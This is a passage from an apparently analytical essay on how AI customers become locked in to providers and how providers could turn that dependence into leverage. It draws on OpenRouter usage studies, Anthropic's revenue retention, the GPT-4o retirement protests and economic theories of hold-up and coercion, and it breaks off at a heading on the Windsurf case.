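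Spending commitments to cloud companies can also make an AI service hard to leave. Many firms promise to spend a certain amount with a cloud company. According to AI Radar, a digest of Amazon's cloud announcements, customers can count Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for workplace chat, towards what they have promised Amazon. If a firm would otherwise have left part of that sum unused, the agent costs it nothing extra. An AI service that Amazon does not sell then has to compete with one that adds nothing to the firm's bill. Separate prices for AI and smaller cloud commitments would make the comparison fairer.

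### Skills, attachment and trust

Narayanan and Kapur expect people who rely on AI to become worse at working without it, but they do not measure this. Schieferdecker cites a study in which 82% of professional developers spent less time writing code. Less practice could weaken their skills, but the study does not show that it has.

When a firm's employees lose skills because AI does their work, the firm's dependence on AI in general grows more than its dependence on one provider. Suppose an insurer's current service is worth 100 to it, a competitor's would be worth 90 after the cost of moving, and doing the work by hand would be worth 60. If its employees lose their skills and the value of doing the work by hand falls to 30, the insurer's dependence on its provider is still 10, because it would switch to the competitor. But if a shortage cut off both services, the insurer would now lose 70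 instead of 40. It could limit this loss by having some employees regularly do the work by hand, though it would give up some of the time AI saves.

Skills in using one product tie people to its provider. An engineer who knows how to divide work among Claude Code's agents, and which mistakes to look for, has to relearn some of this to use Codex. Users have less to relearn as products grow more alike. Barbaste and colleagues found some of Claude Code's technical vocabulary copied word for word in Codex.

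Some users also become attached to a model's manner. In early August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Posts that used words such as "forced" were more than three times as likely as most others to demand rights or a say in the decision, though only 31 posts used such words.

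Few of the protesters wrote about moving to another provider. Lai attributes this to how they saw their companion. One user had named it Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o it was no longer Rui. No competitor could supply the same model, so users could only press OpenAI to bring it back. Lai's sample contains only people who posted under a protest hashtag, so it cannot show how common such attachment is. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger collection of about 57,000 relevant posts. The largest group, 30%, dealt with people's experiences of GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI.

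OpenAI's concession lasted about six months. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use the model through the API, according to *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum. *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-4o and Legacy Models After Two-Week Notice*, from the minor outlet EVLN News, reports that 0.1% of users were still using the model by then, but this figure is uncertain. Attachment to a model keeps people with a provider only while the provider offers that model. Lai suggests that providers keep old models available or let users carry parts of the relationship to a new one.

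Customers may also stay because they cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. Economists call something a *credence good* if buyers cannot verify its quality even after using it, as with much legal advice. Narayanan and Kapur suggest, more speculatively, that AI's help with writing and judgement is similar. A firm cannot easily tell whether a competitor's model would have written a better strategy paper, so it stays with a provider it trusts even if switching would cost almost nothing.

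Two experiments that Schieferdecker describes suggest that people misjudge AI-assisted work even when its quality is measurable. In one, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. In the other, developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time, yet thought the tools had made them 20% more productive. A firm could reduce this uncertainty by having experienced employees compare work from two providers without knowing which provider produced it.

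### An agent as a digital worker

An agent that works for a whole company could combine most of these obstacles to leaving. Narayanan and Kapur's example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Tag, a more capable AI teammate* (2026) describes it as a kind of virtual employee in the chat program Slack that breaks tasks into steps and completes them on its own. Todorova's *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (2026) says it can also follow conversations and use its memory and standing instructions to decide when to join in.

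Ordinary business software mostly holds records that employees have entered deliberately. An agent that worked with every team would also collect unwritten knowledge, such as which exceptions the finance department allows, and teams would come to rely on it in their daily work. Narayanan and Kapur argue that, unless the firm could take this knowledge elsewhere, the agent would be like an employee who could not be dismissed, and harder to leave than even the worst business software. The provider would also have more to gain, because it could compete for the firm's spending on wages as well as its much smaller technology budget. Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect firms to resist such agents.

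An agent is harder for a firm to replace when more of this knowledge exists only in the agent's memory. Chat threads, documents and finished work stay with the firm, and a competing agent could read them if given access. Human employees also take unwritten knowledge with them when they leave, and firms manage with handover notes. An agent could write such notes quickly, but it would leave every team on the same day, and there might be nobody left who knew enough to notice gaps in the notes. Claude Tag was less than six months old in December 2026, so there has been little time to test the argument.

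### What one firm would lose by moving

Suppose an insurer uses one provider for an API call that summarises claims, a coding agent for its engineers, and a company-wide agent with two years of memory.

| Service | What the insurer keeps | What it has to rebuild | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| API call | Claim files, prompts, tests | Prompt adjustments, error handling, caching | Cached text and any fine-tuned version |
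| Coding agent | Code, instruction files, some session history | Permissions, tool connections, engineers' habits | Features specific to the provider, parts of the agent's memory |
| Company-wide agent | Documents, chat threads, finished work | Permissions and connections for every team, shared procedures | Unwritten knowledge, employees' trust in the agent |

Suppose switching providers would cost the insurer $12,000 for the API call, $240,000 for the coding agent and $2.4 million for the company-wide agent. If it plans to use each service for another twelve months, those costs come to $1,000, $20,000 and $200,000 a month. Its present provider could charge up to that much more than an equally good competitor before the insurer would save money by leaving. The insurer could move the API call almost at once and keep the other two services where they are. But if one minimum-spend contract covered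 all three, moving the API call might not reduce its bill from the present provider.

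## How easily customers switch in practice

Researchers cannot observe lock-in directly, because a customer that stays with its provider may be unable to afford the move or may already have the service that suits it best. They therefore look at what customers do when a competitor releases a better model or charges less. Most of the evidence comes from customers that use models through an API, which is the easiest type of service to leave. Much less is public about coding agents and company-wide agents.

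### What happens when a better model appears

Most of the studies use records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to more than 400 models through one interface. A customer switches models by changing one line of text, and pays the developer's usual price plus a small fee. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that about 2% of the world's AI tokens pass through OpenRouter. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) points out that OpenRouter's customers are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch. Large enterprises with negotiated contracts are missing from the records, so the results probably overstate how readily an average business switches.

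*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked the daily usage of 249 models from January to April 2025 and examined how it changed around three major releases. Customers took up each new model within weeks. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of the previous Claude model fell while usage of competing models barely changed. Claude 3.7 also remained more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini scored higher on a coding benchmark and cost $1.25 per million tokens, compared with $3 for Claude. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that benchmarks miss, a stronger brand, or better integration with coding tools, though only the integration resembles a switching cost.

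Over a longer period, competitors took much more. Zhang and colleagues followed weekly sales of model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. Twelve weeks after its launch period, the median frontier version had lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue, and after a year it had lost 96%. Newer versions from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share, or two thirds under a different definition of the frontier.

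A falling share does not always mean that customers have left, because the market was growing about twelvefold a year. A model version that earns $1 million in a $10 million market has a 10% share. If a year later it earns $920,000 in a $120 million market, its share is 0.8%, although its revenue has fallen by only 8%. That was the median fall in revenue for frontier versions still on sale after a year. But Zhang and colleagues also found that versions lost share within individual applications, so existing customers were giving at least their new work to other models.

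A frontier model version lost half its share of programming work in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, but lost no share of translation. Translation customers may be locked in, or they may have no use for a better model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that, of twelve uses, translation relied on the least capable models, which favours the second explanation.

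Other studies follow customers from the week or month they first used a model. Borri and colleagues tracked new accounts at five providers and found that 41 to 58% used the same provider again within twelve weeks. Only 6.4% of Meta's new accounts and 12.8% of Anthropic's were still active in the twelfth week. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) also found that most customers soon left, though some groups stayed longer. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month.

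Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, think that the first model able to do a difficult job keeps the customers who needed it, because they build their systems around it. That would be lock-in, but they may instead have stayed because no better model was available. The low retention figures are also hard to interpret, because an account that tried a model once counts as much as a firm that runs its business on it, and a customer that leaves OpenRouter may keep buying from the same provider directly.

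### How customers respond to prices

If customers are locked in, a provider can raise its price without losing many of them. Economists measure how customers respond to price using the *price elasticity*, the percentage change in usage that follows a 1% change in price. This elasticity is hard to estimate for frontier models. Providers rarely change the price of a closed model (in 1.8% of weeks, according to Demirer and colleagues), and simply comparing usage between cheaper and more expensive models is misleading because better models usually cost more.

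Demirer and colleagues avoided the second problem by comparing companies that run the same open-weight model at different prices. A 1% higher price was associated with about 1.1% less usage. This is a moderate response, but customers who switch between companies running the same model don't need to adjust their prompts or test quality. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many customers. When Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with account-level data, they found no statistically significant effect under the strictest controls.

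Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. They conclude that providers of trusted models can charge high prices for important work, but their comparison does not separate the effect of price from that of quality. None of these estimates measures how many customers a frontier provider would lose by raising its own price, which is the most important number for judging lock-in.

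*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) measures the cost of moving one long conversation between two inexpensive Chinese models. At 200,000 tokens, the first request to the new provider cost about 26 times as much as another request to the old one, which had already stored the conversation. The increase came only from losing the old provider's discount for stored conversations, since the new provider charged 44% less than the old one would have charged to process the conversation from scratch. The customer would start to get a similar discount from the new provider with the next request. If later requests cost the same at both providers, the move costs as much as about 25 extra requests.

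### How many providers customers use

A customer that already uses several providers should find it easier to leave any one of them, because it has accounts with the others and some experience of their models. Estimates of how common this *multihoming* is differ widely. The table includes a survey of chatbot users from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) and Ramp's October payment data.

| Source | Customers | Share using more than one |
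|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mid-2025 | About 50% used several models in a month |
| Borri and colleagues | OpenRouter accounts, 2024–2026 | 70% used several providers |
| Borri and colleagues | Applications on OpenRouter, April 2026 | 35.8% used several models in a month |
| Ramp | US firms that pay for AI, October 2026 | At least 50% paid both OpenAI and Anthropic |
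| *Beyond Benchmarks* | 170 chatbot users | 82.4% used several services |

Most of the Azure firms that used several models still gave more than 90% of their work to one. Demirer and colleagues take this to mean that firms were trying out other models without relying on them. Nearly all the popular models on Azure were OpenAI's at the time, so a firm that used two models may have had only one provider. A firm that used one OpenAI model on Azure and bought Claude elsewhere would count as using a single model.

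Most OpenRouter accounts used at least two providers, but the median application sent all its tokens to one model. A firm may run its claims software on Claude and its customer chat on Gemini, and still have no tested replacement for either. Using several providers this way limits how much of the firm any one of them can disrupt, but it does little to keep the claims software running if Claude becomes unavailable.

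More of Ramp's customers now pay Anthropic than OpenAI, but most of those that pay Anthropic also pay OpenAI. At least 28.6% of Ramp's customers paid both companies, which is 70% of those that paid OpenAI. At most 16.2% paid Anthropic but not OpenAI. Only these firms can have replaced OpenAI completely, and some of them will have chosen Anthropic from the start. These counts do not measure how firms divide their spending, so a firm that pays both may have moved most of its work to Anthropic and kept a few ChatGPT subscriptions.

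Individuals also add services more readily than they drop them. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, respondents used 2.8 chatbots on average. Of the 21 people who had made Gemini their main chatbot after using another, 18 had come from ChatGPT. The survey attributes this to the ease of switching, but most people had also started with ChatGPT. The interviews in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) suggest that how hard it is to switch depends on the task. People can easily try a new chatbot for a new purpose, but their older conversations give them a reason to keep using the first one. One participant kept using Gemini for questions about hobbies because it already had information about their love of birds and a new model would start without it.

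### What Anthropic's revenue retention means

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026 and added results up to 30 September in a November amendment. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, more than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, an average of roughly $230 each. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest together accounted for about 25% over that period and 21% in the third quarter.

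Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Demirer and colleagues found that each closed model cost nearly the same wherever it was sold, so a customer saves little by switching sellers. But a firm that buys through a cloud company can often switch models under the same contract and security approval, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic and more dependent on the cloud company.

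The most striking figure in Sacra's account is Anthropic's *net revenue retention* of about 900%. This measure takes the customers a company had a year ago and divides what they pay now by what they paid then. Anthropic's earlier customers, as a group, were paying nine times as much. That looks like powerful evidence of lock-in, but rapid growth can hide a large number of departures. If customers who accounted for a share *x* of last year's revenue have left, and the others now spend *g* times as much as before, net revenue retention is

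(1 − *x*) × *g*.

Nine times last year's revenue from the same customers could mean that nobody left and everyone spent nine times as much, or that customers who had provided 40% of the revenue left and the others spent fifteen times as much (0.6 × 15 = 9). If the others had spent only 10% more, the same departures would have produced a retention rate of 66%.

Gross revenue retention would be more informative because it ignores increases in customers' spending. It would be 100% in the first case and at most 60% in the second. Even 100% would not prove lock-in, since satisfied customers also stay. Both measures are less useful while AI use is growing, because a firm that has just found many new uses for Claude has little reason to look for a replacement. Retention will become a better test when spending levels off. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though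 he thinks it has probably picked up again.

### Why more customers do not use open-weight models

If closed models cost much more than open-weight models of similar quality, customers who keep paying may be locked in. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a January 2026 article from MIT's business school that describes research on OpenRouter usage between May and September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens, at an average price of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. Taboga calls this a sixfold difference in price, but $1.86 is about eight times $0.23. Moving work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the world economy, according to an estimate in the article.

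The 10% gap in performance could matter more than the gap in price. Suppose an insurer uses 10 billion tokens a month to process 100,000 claims. At those prices it would pay $18,600 for a closed model and $2,300 for an open one, a saving of $16,300. If the open model makes mistakes on two more claims in every hundred, and each costs $10 to correct, the extra mistakes cost $20,000 a month, so the insurer should keep the closed model even if switching is free. If each mistake costs only $5, switching saves $6,300 a month, or $75,600 over a year. But if migration costs $100,000 and the insurer plans only a year ahead, it is locked in. OpenRouter's records would look the same whether the insurer stayed because of the mistakes or because of the migration cost.

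Taboga considers switching costs part of the explanation, along with reliability and trust. Banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier that accepts legal liability, which they don't get by downloading a model. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and some customers worry about laws that require Chinese companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence services. A firm can avoid sending data to China by running the model itself, but it then needs chips and specialists. Demirer and colleagues add that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, and that customers may undervalue open models because the brands are less familiar. Of these explanations, only switching costs amount to lock-in, so the $25 billion estimate also includes what customers pay for other differences between closed and open models, some of which may be worth the money.

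Open models also lag behind the best closed ones. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the gap was about three months. Many customers can accept a model that is three months behind, so a closed provider would find it hard to charge them a large premium for long. But the newest open models cost much more to use than the average open model. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a standard set of tests cost 29% less to run on it than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast as either. Within days, Moonshot ran short of computing power and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

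Much of the work on OpenRouter has moved to different models since the $25 billion estimate. Taboga reports that the share of OpenRouter's tokens processed by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July, although the number of tokens they processed nearly tripled. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its work from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

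Spending has shifted much less than usage. Borri and colleagues found that in April 2026 open models processed 48% of OpenRouter's tokens but received only 15% of the spending. The gap is partly due to open models' low prices, but spending also became more concentrated among a few model developers between 2024 and 2026, with a standard index of concentration rising 72%. Large price differences can evidently overcome switching costs for routine work, while the best-paid work has stayed with a few companies.

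### Will lock-in grow or shrink?

Narayanan and Kapur expect lock-in to come from products, because they think models alone will become a commodity. At least three companies offer frontier models that perform similarly, and customers can easily see this from benchmarks. The companies have similar costs and can all serve the whole market, unlike railways, which often had local monopolies. They can change prices freely, and cheaper models would make it hard for them to jointly keep prices high. Software that directs requests to different providers has removed most of the remaining difficulty of switching. These conditions are close to those for Bertrand competition, in which prices fall to cost.

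Narayanan and Kapur support this with the history of six industries that needed huge investments, including railways, telecommunications and aviation. Most of the companies that built the infrastructure kept little of the value it created. Airlines, for example, typically earn net margins of 2 to 4%. AI companies could not make up for margins that low with volume. To recover a projected investment of $4–8 trillion over five years at a margin of 5%, they would need annual revenue of $16–32 trillion, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output. Cloud computing was one of two partial exceptions. Cloud providers kept more of the value by making it hard for customers to leave, with fees for taking data out and contracts with minimum spending. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to do the same with coding agents and digital workers.

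The evidence so far only partly supports the first half of this argument. Customers adopt new models quickly, but they have paid more for Claude than for competitors with better test results, and no model leads in every use. Fradkin concludes that models differ in ways that let providers keep customers and charge more. Anthropic's revenue is also far higher than what it spends on computing answers. Narayanan and Kapur think today's high prices are temporary, because they result from a shortage of computing power and companies are still adding capacity. They dispute the view of the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects scarcity to keep margins high.

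The opposite view is that AI agents will handle migration and so weaken product lock-in. An agent can rewrite the code that connects a firm to its provider, adjust prompts until they pass the firm's tests, and translate permissions from one format to another. It can also run the old and new systems side by side and report where their answers differ. Marro and Torr's argument about agents and online platforms supports this view. If it is right, the products that Narayanan and Kapur worry about would also help customers switch to another provider.

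This would help most where technical work makes up most of the switching cost. In the earlier example, replacing its coding agent would cost an insurer $240,000, and replacing its company-wide agent would cost $2.4 million. Suppose technical work accounts for $180,000 of the first sum and $600,000 of the second, and agents reduce the cost of that work by 80%. Replacing the coding agent would then cost $96,000, or 60% less. Replacing the company-wide agent would still cost $1.92 million, only 20% less, because most of the cost comes from lost knowledge, new approvals and disruption to employees' work. Agents cannot copy a memory that the old provider will not export, or end a contract early. Cheaper programming may also lead firms to build many more connections to their provider, leaving them with more to move.

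Better data could show which view is closer to the truth. Researchers could track whether the same firms move their API calls, coding agents and company-wide agents to a competitor after it releases a clearly better product. If Narayanan and Kapur are right, firms will move their API calls within weeks but not their agents, and firms that have used an agent for longer will be less likely to replace it. If agents are making it easy to switch, this difference should shrink as agents improve, even among long-standing customers. Researchers could also compare prices. If a provider charges existing customers more at renewal than it charges new ones for the same service, and loses few of them, those customers probably find it hard to switch.

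Records of completed migrations would help too, especially if they included the hours of human work and what the firm lost. But firms that choose to move are likely to be the ones that can move easily. Forced moves, such as those after a provider withdraws a product, would give a better estimate of how hard switching is because they include customers who would otherwise have stayed.

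## How dependence becomes leverage

A customer that would struggle to leave its provider still makes its own decisions until the provider uses that difficulty to change them. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the classic account of this step, the sociologist Emerson argued that power belongs to a relationship rather than a person, and that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when it badly wants what A supplies, and less when it can get the same thing elsewhere without much expense or difficulty. This is close to the definition of dependence as the gap between what a customer has and its outside option.

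Emerson measured A's power over B by how much of B's resistance A could overcome, on any subject. A firm that needs a provider's answers might therefore give way to the provider on something unrelated to AI. This power is only a potential and becomes visible when the provider demands something the firm does not want to do, so a provider could have it for years without leaving any evidence.

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman applied similar reasoning to trade between countries. Nazi Germany had arranged its trade so that an interruption would hurt its smaller neighbours more than itself, which let it extract concessions from them. Eichengreen describes this as Hirschman's "influence effect" (*Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*). Both sides can gain from trade without being equally able to give it up. For example, trade worth $1 billion a year to each of two countries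 may be a tenth of one economy and a hundredth of the other.

### The hold-up problem

Dependence can also arise between firms that had many partners to choose from at the start. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 for running it. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then find an excuse to cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the printer still does better by accepting than by switching customers. Economists call it *hold-up* when one side makes an investment that is worth most within the relationship and the other side then demands better terms.

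The printer can also take advantage of the publisher. If a newspaper must come out tomorrow and no other press is available, the printer can claim that the press has broken down and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, generally do not.

An AI customer invests in a particular model when it fits its prompts, permissions and working habits to that model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) suggests that such investments let competing providers keep a surplus that price competition would otherwise remove. The amount a customer has at risk varies a good deal. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) considers model APIs easier to replace than ordinary business applications, because several providers offer similar capabilities and the customer keeps its own code.

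### When a threat works

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, model states that threaten to withhold goods, finance or technology from other countries. A threat differs from the ordinary risk of an interruption because it names something the target can do to avoid the harm. Applied to an AI provider, a threat needs four conditions to work:

- The customer loses more by refusing than by complying.
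- The provider can bear its own loss if it carries out the threat.
- The customer believes that the provider would carry it out.
- Compliance ends the threat.

Suppose a firm's AI agents produce $1 million of work a day, and their provider threatens to withdraw them at once. Switching to an equally good competitor takes 30 days, during which the firm loses 40% of this output, or $12 million. The switch costs another $2 million. Withdrawal would therefore cost the firm $14 million, so the firm does better to accept any demand that costs less.

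The provider would lose money too if it carried out the threat. If the firm pays $1 million a month, half of it margin, and would have stayed for another year, the provider gives up $6 million. If other customers hear of the withdrawal and move work that would have earned the provider another $4 million, the total cost is $10 million. When computing power is scarce, the provider may be able to sell the freed capacity to someone else at the same price, which would leave only the $4 million lost from other customers.

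The firm's loss depends heavily on how much time it has:

| Situation | Lost output | Cost of moving | Double fees | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden withdrawal, 30-day migration | $12 million | $2 million | None | $14 million |
| Sudden withdrawal, 15-day migration | $6 million | $2 million | None | $8 million |
| Withdrawal with 30 days' notice | None | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |

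If the firm halves its migration time, the provider can no longer force it to accept a demand that would cost it $9 million. Advance notice helps the firm even more, because it can build the new system while the old one is still running. Most of the provider's leverage in this example comes from its ability to stop the service suddenly.

A contract that guarantees notice does not remove this leverage completely. Klein and colleagues point out that a printer's threat to pull out its press can be credible even if it is illegal, because a short delay costs the publisher so much. If a court took ten days to restore the AI service, the firm would lose $4 million in the meantime. It could claim damages later, but it might not be able to wait for them.

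It is harder for the provider to convince the firm that it would carry out the threat than that it could afford to. Once the firm has refused, punishing it would cost the provider $10 million and bring in nothing from that firm, so the firm may suspect a bluff. Clayton and colleagues explain that a state can make its threats credible by dealing with many targets over time. If the provider expects ten other customers to make concessions worth $3 million each after seeing it punish the firm, it expects to gain $30 million from carrying out the threat. But those customers may also prepare to leave.

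If the provider is likely to make further demands, the firm has less reason to comply. Meeting three demands of $5 million each would cost it $15 million, more than an immediate withdrawal would. It would do better to pay once, use the time to prepare its move and then leave, at a total cost of $8 million. A provider that wants lasting influence therefore has a reason to limit its demands. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about powerful states, which can gain by binding themselves to rules so that other countries do not build costly alternatives.

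Such promises are difficult to write. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) studies developers who build AI agents on another company's platform. A promise never to change anything would be too rigid, because the platform may later need to raise fees to cover higher computing costs or remove an agent that has become unsafe. Without a promise, developers invest less, and the platform loses some of the business they would have brought. Klein and colleagues note that customers who fear hold-up may also pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise need.

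A provider can gain much more from a concession than the customer loses by making it. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), each target weighs only its own losses, while the dominant state also considers how the target's compliance affects everyone else. Suppose a provider asks 50 firms to stop using a competitor's model. Each firm might agree because it would lose only $1 million, even though the competitor needs their combined business to cover its fixed costs.

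### What a provider can change

Price is the most visible lever, because a customer can see an increase on its bill and compare it with competitors' prices. Changes to other terms can make a deal less valuable even when the agreed price stays the same. *Going Headless?* (2026) gives the example of a specialist AI firm that shares revenue with a larger company that sends it customers. The percentage split stays fixed, but the larger company can send less traffic, change the refund rules or move the firm's product to a less prominent place. The paper advises such firms to negotiate minimum terms, notice of API changes, audit rights and help with the transition when a contract ends.

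Terms of use affect a customer's conduct more directly. They can forbid certain uses, require the customer to accept liability or let the provider keep data. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, distinguishes between the power to deny access to a network and the power to gather information from what passes through it. A provider that handles a firm's documents might use both by granting access only if the firm lets it learn from those documents.

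A provider can also restrict access without ending the service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) treats the choice of who may use the most capable model as a separate source of leverage. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 generally but limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Such a limit may be justified on safety grounds and still give the provider a say in which firms use the best tools. A company that supplies a customer's AI, cloud storage and office software could threaten to withhold all of them at once. Clayton and colleagues call this a joint threat, and show that it is more powerful than a threat to withhold one input.

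Quality and speed are easier to change unnoticed. A provider can slow its responses, reduce the amount of text a model accepts or send requests to a cheaper model. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) explains that customers often cannot tell deliberate degradation from chance, because model outputs vary anyway. A provider can save money by degrading service secretly, but to extract a concession it must at least hint that the worse service is connected to its demand, because a customer cannot give in to a threat it does not know about.

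Besanson considers a provider that competes with its customers by selling its own application. The provider gains from giving those customers worse service only if the profit from the users it wins exceeds the API revenue it loses. Software that lets customers send their requests to other providers weakens this incentive. Besanson's economic model includes only one provider, so it fits products built closely around one AI model better than products that can easily use several.

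Lock-in can benefit a provider and lead to worse service even if the provider never threatens anyone. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a locked-in customer monitors its supplier less, so the supplier does less to prevent harm. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers, the probability of harm falls from 37% to 27% when the switching cost falls from 9 to 1 on the model's scale.

Unlike the other levers, influence over the content of answers requires neither a threat nor the customer's agreement. If a firm asks its AI service which software to buy and the model favours the provider's own products, the firm believes that it has made its own choice. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, include control over AI-mediated information among the ways in which a small group could shape what people know and believe. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure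 how often this happens. A customer that relies on one model for advice is more exposed than one that compares answers from several, and it may not notice the bias even if it could switch providers for free.

### Why small customers bargain worse

Suppose one large customer earns a provider $6 million a year in margin, and 1,000 small ones earn it $6,000 each. If the large customer refuses a new clause on data, the provider has $6 million a year at stake and will probably negotiate. If a small one refuses, even a few hours of a lawyer's time may cost the provider more than the $6,000 a year it could lose. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes model providers whose non-negotiable terms disclaim responsibility and leave the firms that use the models to absorb the legal and reputational risks.

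The small customers together are worth as much as the large one, but they have to act together to use that leverage. Suppose removing the clause would save each of them $1,000 a year, and a campaign to remove it would cost $20,000. As a group they would gain $1 million a year, yet no single customer has a reason to pay for the campaign, and each would benefit from its success without contributing. Emerson's remedy is a coalition, such as a buyers' association that negotiates for all its members, so that the stronger party cannot replace one weak partner with another.

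Emerson lists three other ways to make a relationship more equal. The weaker party can want the service less, find another source or make itself more valuable to the stronger party. A customer of an AI provider could have people keep doing some of the work, test a second provider or become a partner whose success helps the provider win other business. Even without these steps, small customers have some protection, because a provider that offers everyone the same terms cannot make them worse for customers who are locked in without also driving away those who can leave.

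### When several providers act as one

The $14 million loss in the earlier example assumes that a competitor will take the firm's business. If every provider refused, the firm could not finish its migration and would keep losing $400,000 a day, or $146 million over a year. Providers could all refuse because they had agreed to, because they had independently adopted similar rules, or because a government had ordered them to. In each case, the firm would lose its outside option unless it could run an open-weight model itself.

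Clayton and colleagues give a formula for the loss when a group of suppliers cuts a country off from an input such as a payment system. The loss, measured in the logarithm of the country's output, is

*k*/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω)).

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending on the input that goes to the group. The number *k* is larger when the input takes up more of the country's total spending. σ, which must be above 1, measures how easily the country can replace one supplier's version with another's. If σ rises from 2 to 5, the loss falls by three quarters.

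The loss grows faster than Ω. For a supplier with a 40% share, the logarithm is 0.51. If it acts together with another supplier of the same size, Ω becomes 80% and the logarithm 1.61, so the loss is about three times as large. At 99%, the logarithm reaches 4.61. If an outside supplier then grows from 1% to 10% of the market, the logarithm halves to 2.30, but further growth to 20% only lowers it to 1.61. For this reason, Clayton and colleagues think that an alternative with a 10% share can protect a medium-sized economy from much of the coercion it might face. They also find that most threats are weak, because the state making them does not control enough of the supply or the target can easily find substitutes.

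An AI provider with a 10% share might offer less protection than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that the target can buy more from the remaining suppliers at an unchanged price. This is reasonable for one firm, but if thousands of firms lost service in the same week, a small provider would not have enough chips to serve them all.

### When dependence runs both ways

A provider may also depend on its customer for revenue, data, computing power or legal permission to operate. Emerson's *power advantage* is the difference between how much each side can make the other do. In the earlier example, the firm's dependence is $14 million and the provider's is $6 million, the margin it would lose if the firm left. The provider's advantage is therefore $8 million, falling to $2 million if the firm halves its migration time.

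Emerson points out that two parties who depend heavily and equally on each other can each exert a great deal of control over the other, even if neither dominates. Eichengreen notes that Hirschman paid little attention to retaliation because Germany's neighbours had been too weak to retaliate. China, by contrast, answered American tariffs and export controls with its own, including controls on critical minerals, before the two countries agreed to a truce in late 2025. When both sides can retaliate, each has a reason for restraint, but a misjudgement can do great damage.

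The speed of the losses matters as well as their size. If the provider cuts off the firm in the example, the firm loses $400,000 a day, while the provider loses $500,000 a month in margin. After a week, the firm has lost $2.8 million and the provider less than $120,000, not counting any damage to the provider's reputation. A firm with a tested substitute can hold out for months, long enough for the lost margin to matter to the provider.

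## Leverage over businesses and individual users

AI providers can withdraw access from their business customers. A clear example came in June 2025, when Anthropic withdrew access to its Claude models from Windsurf, a company that sold a coding assistant offering models from several providers. Claude models were among the most popular for coding. A few weeks earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor, was buying Windsurf for $3 billion.

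### The Windsurf case

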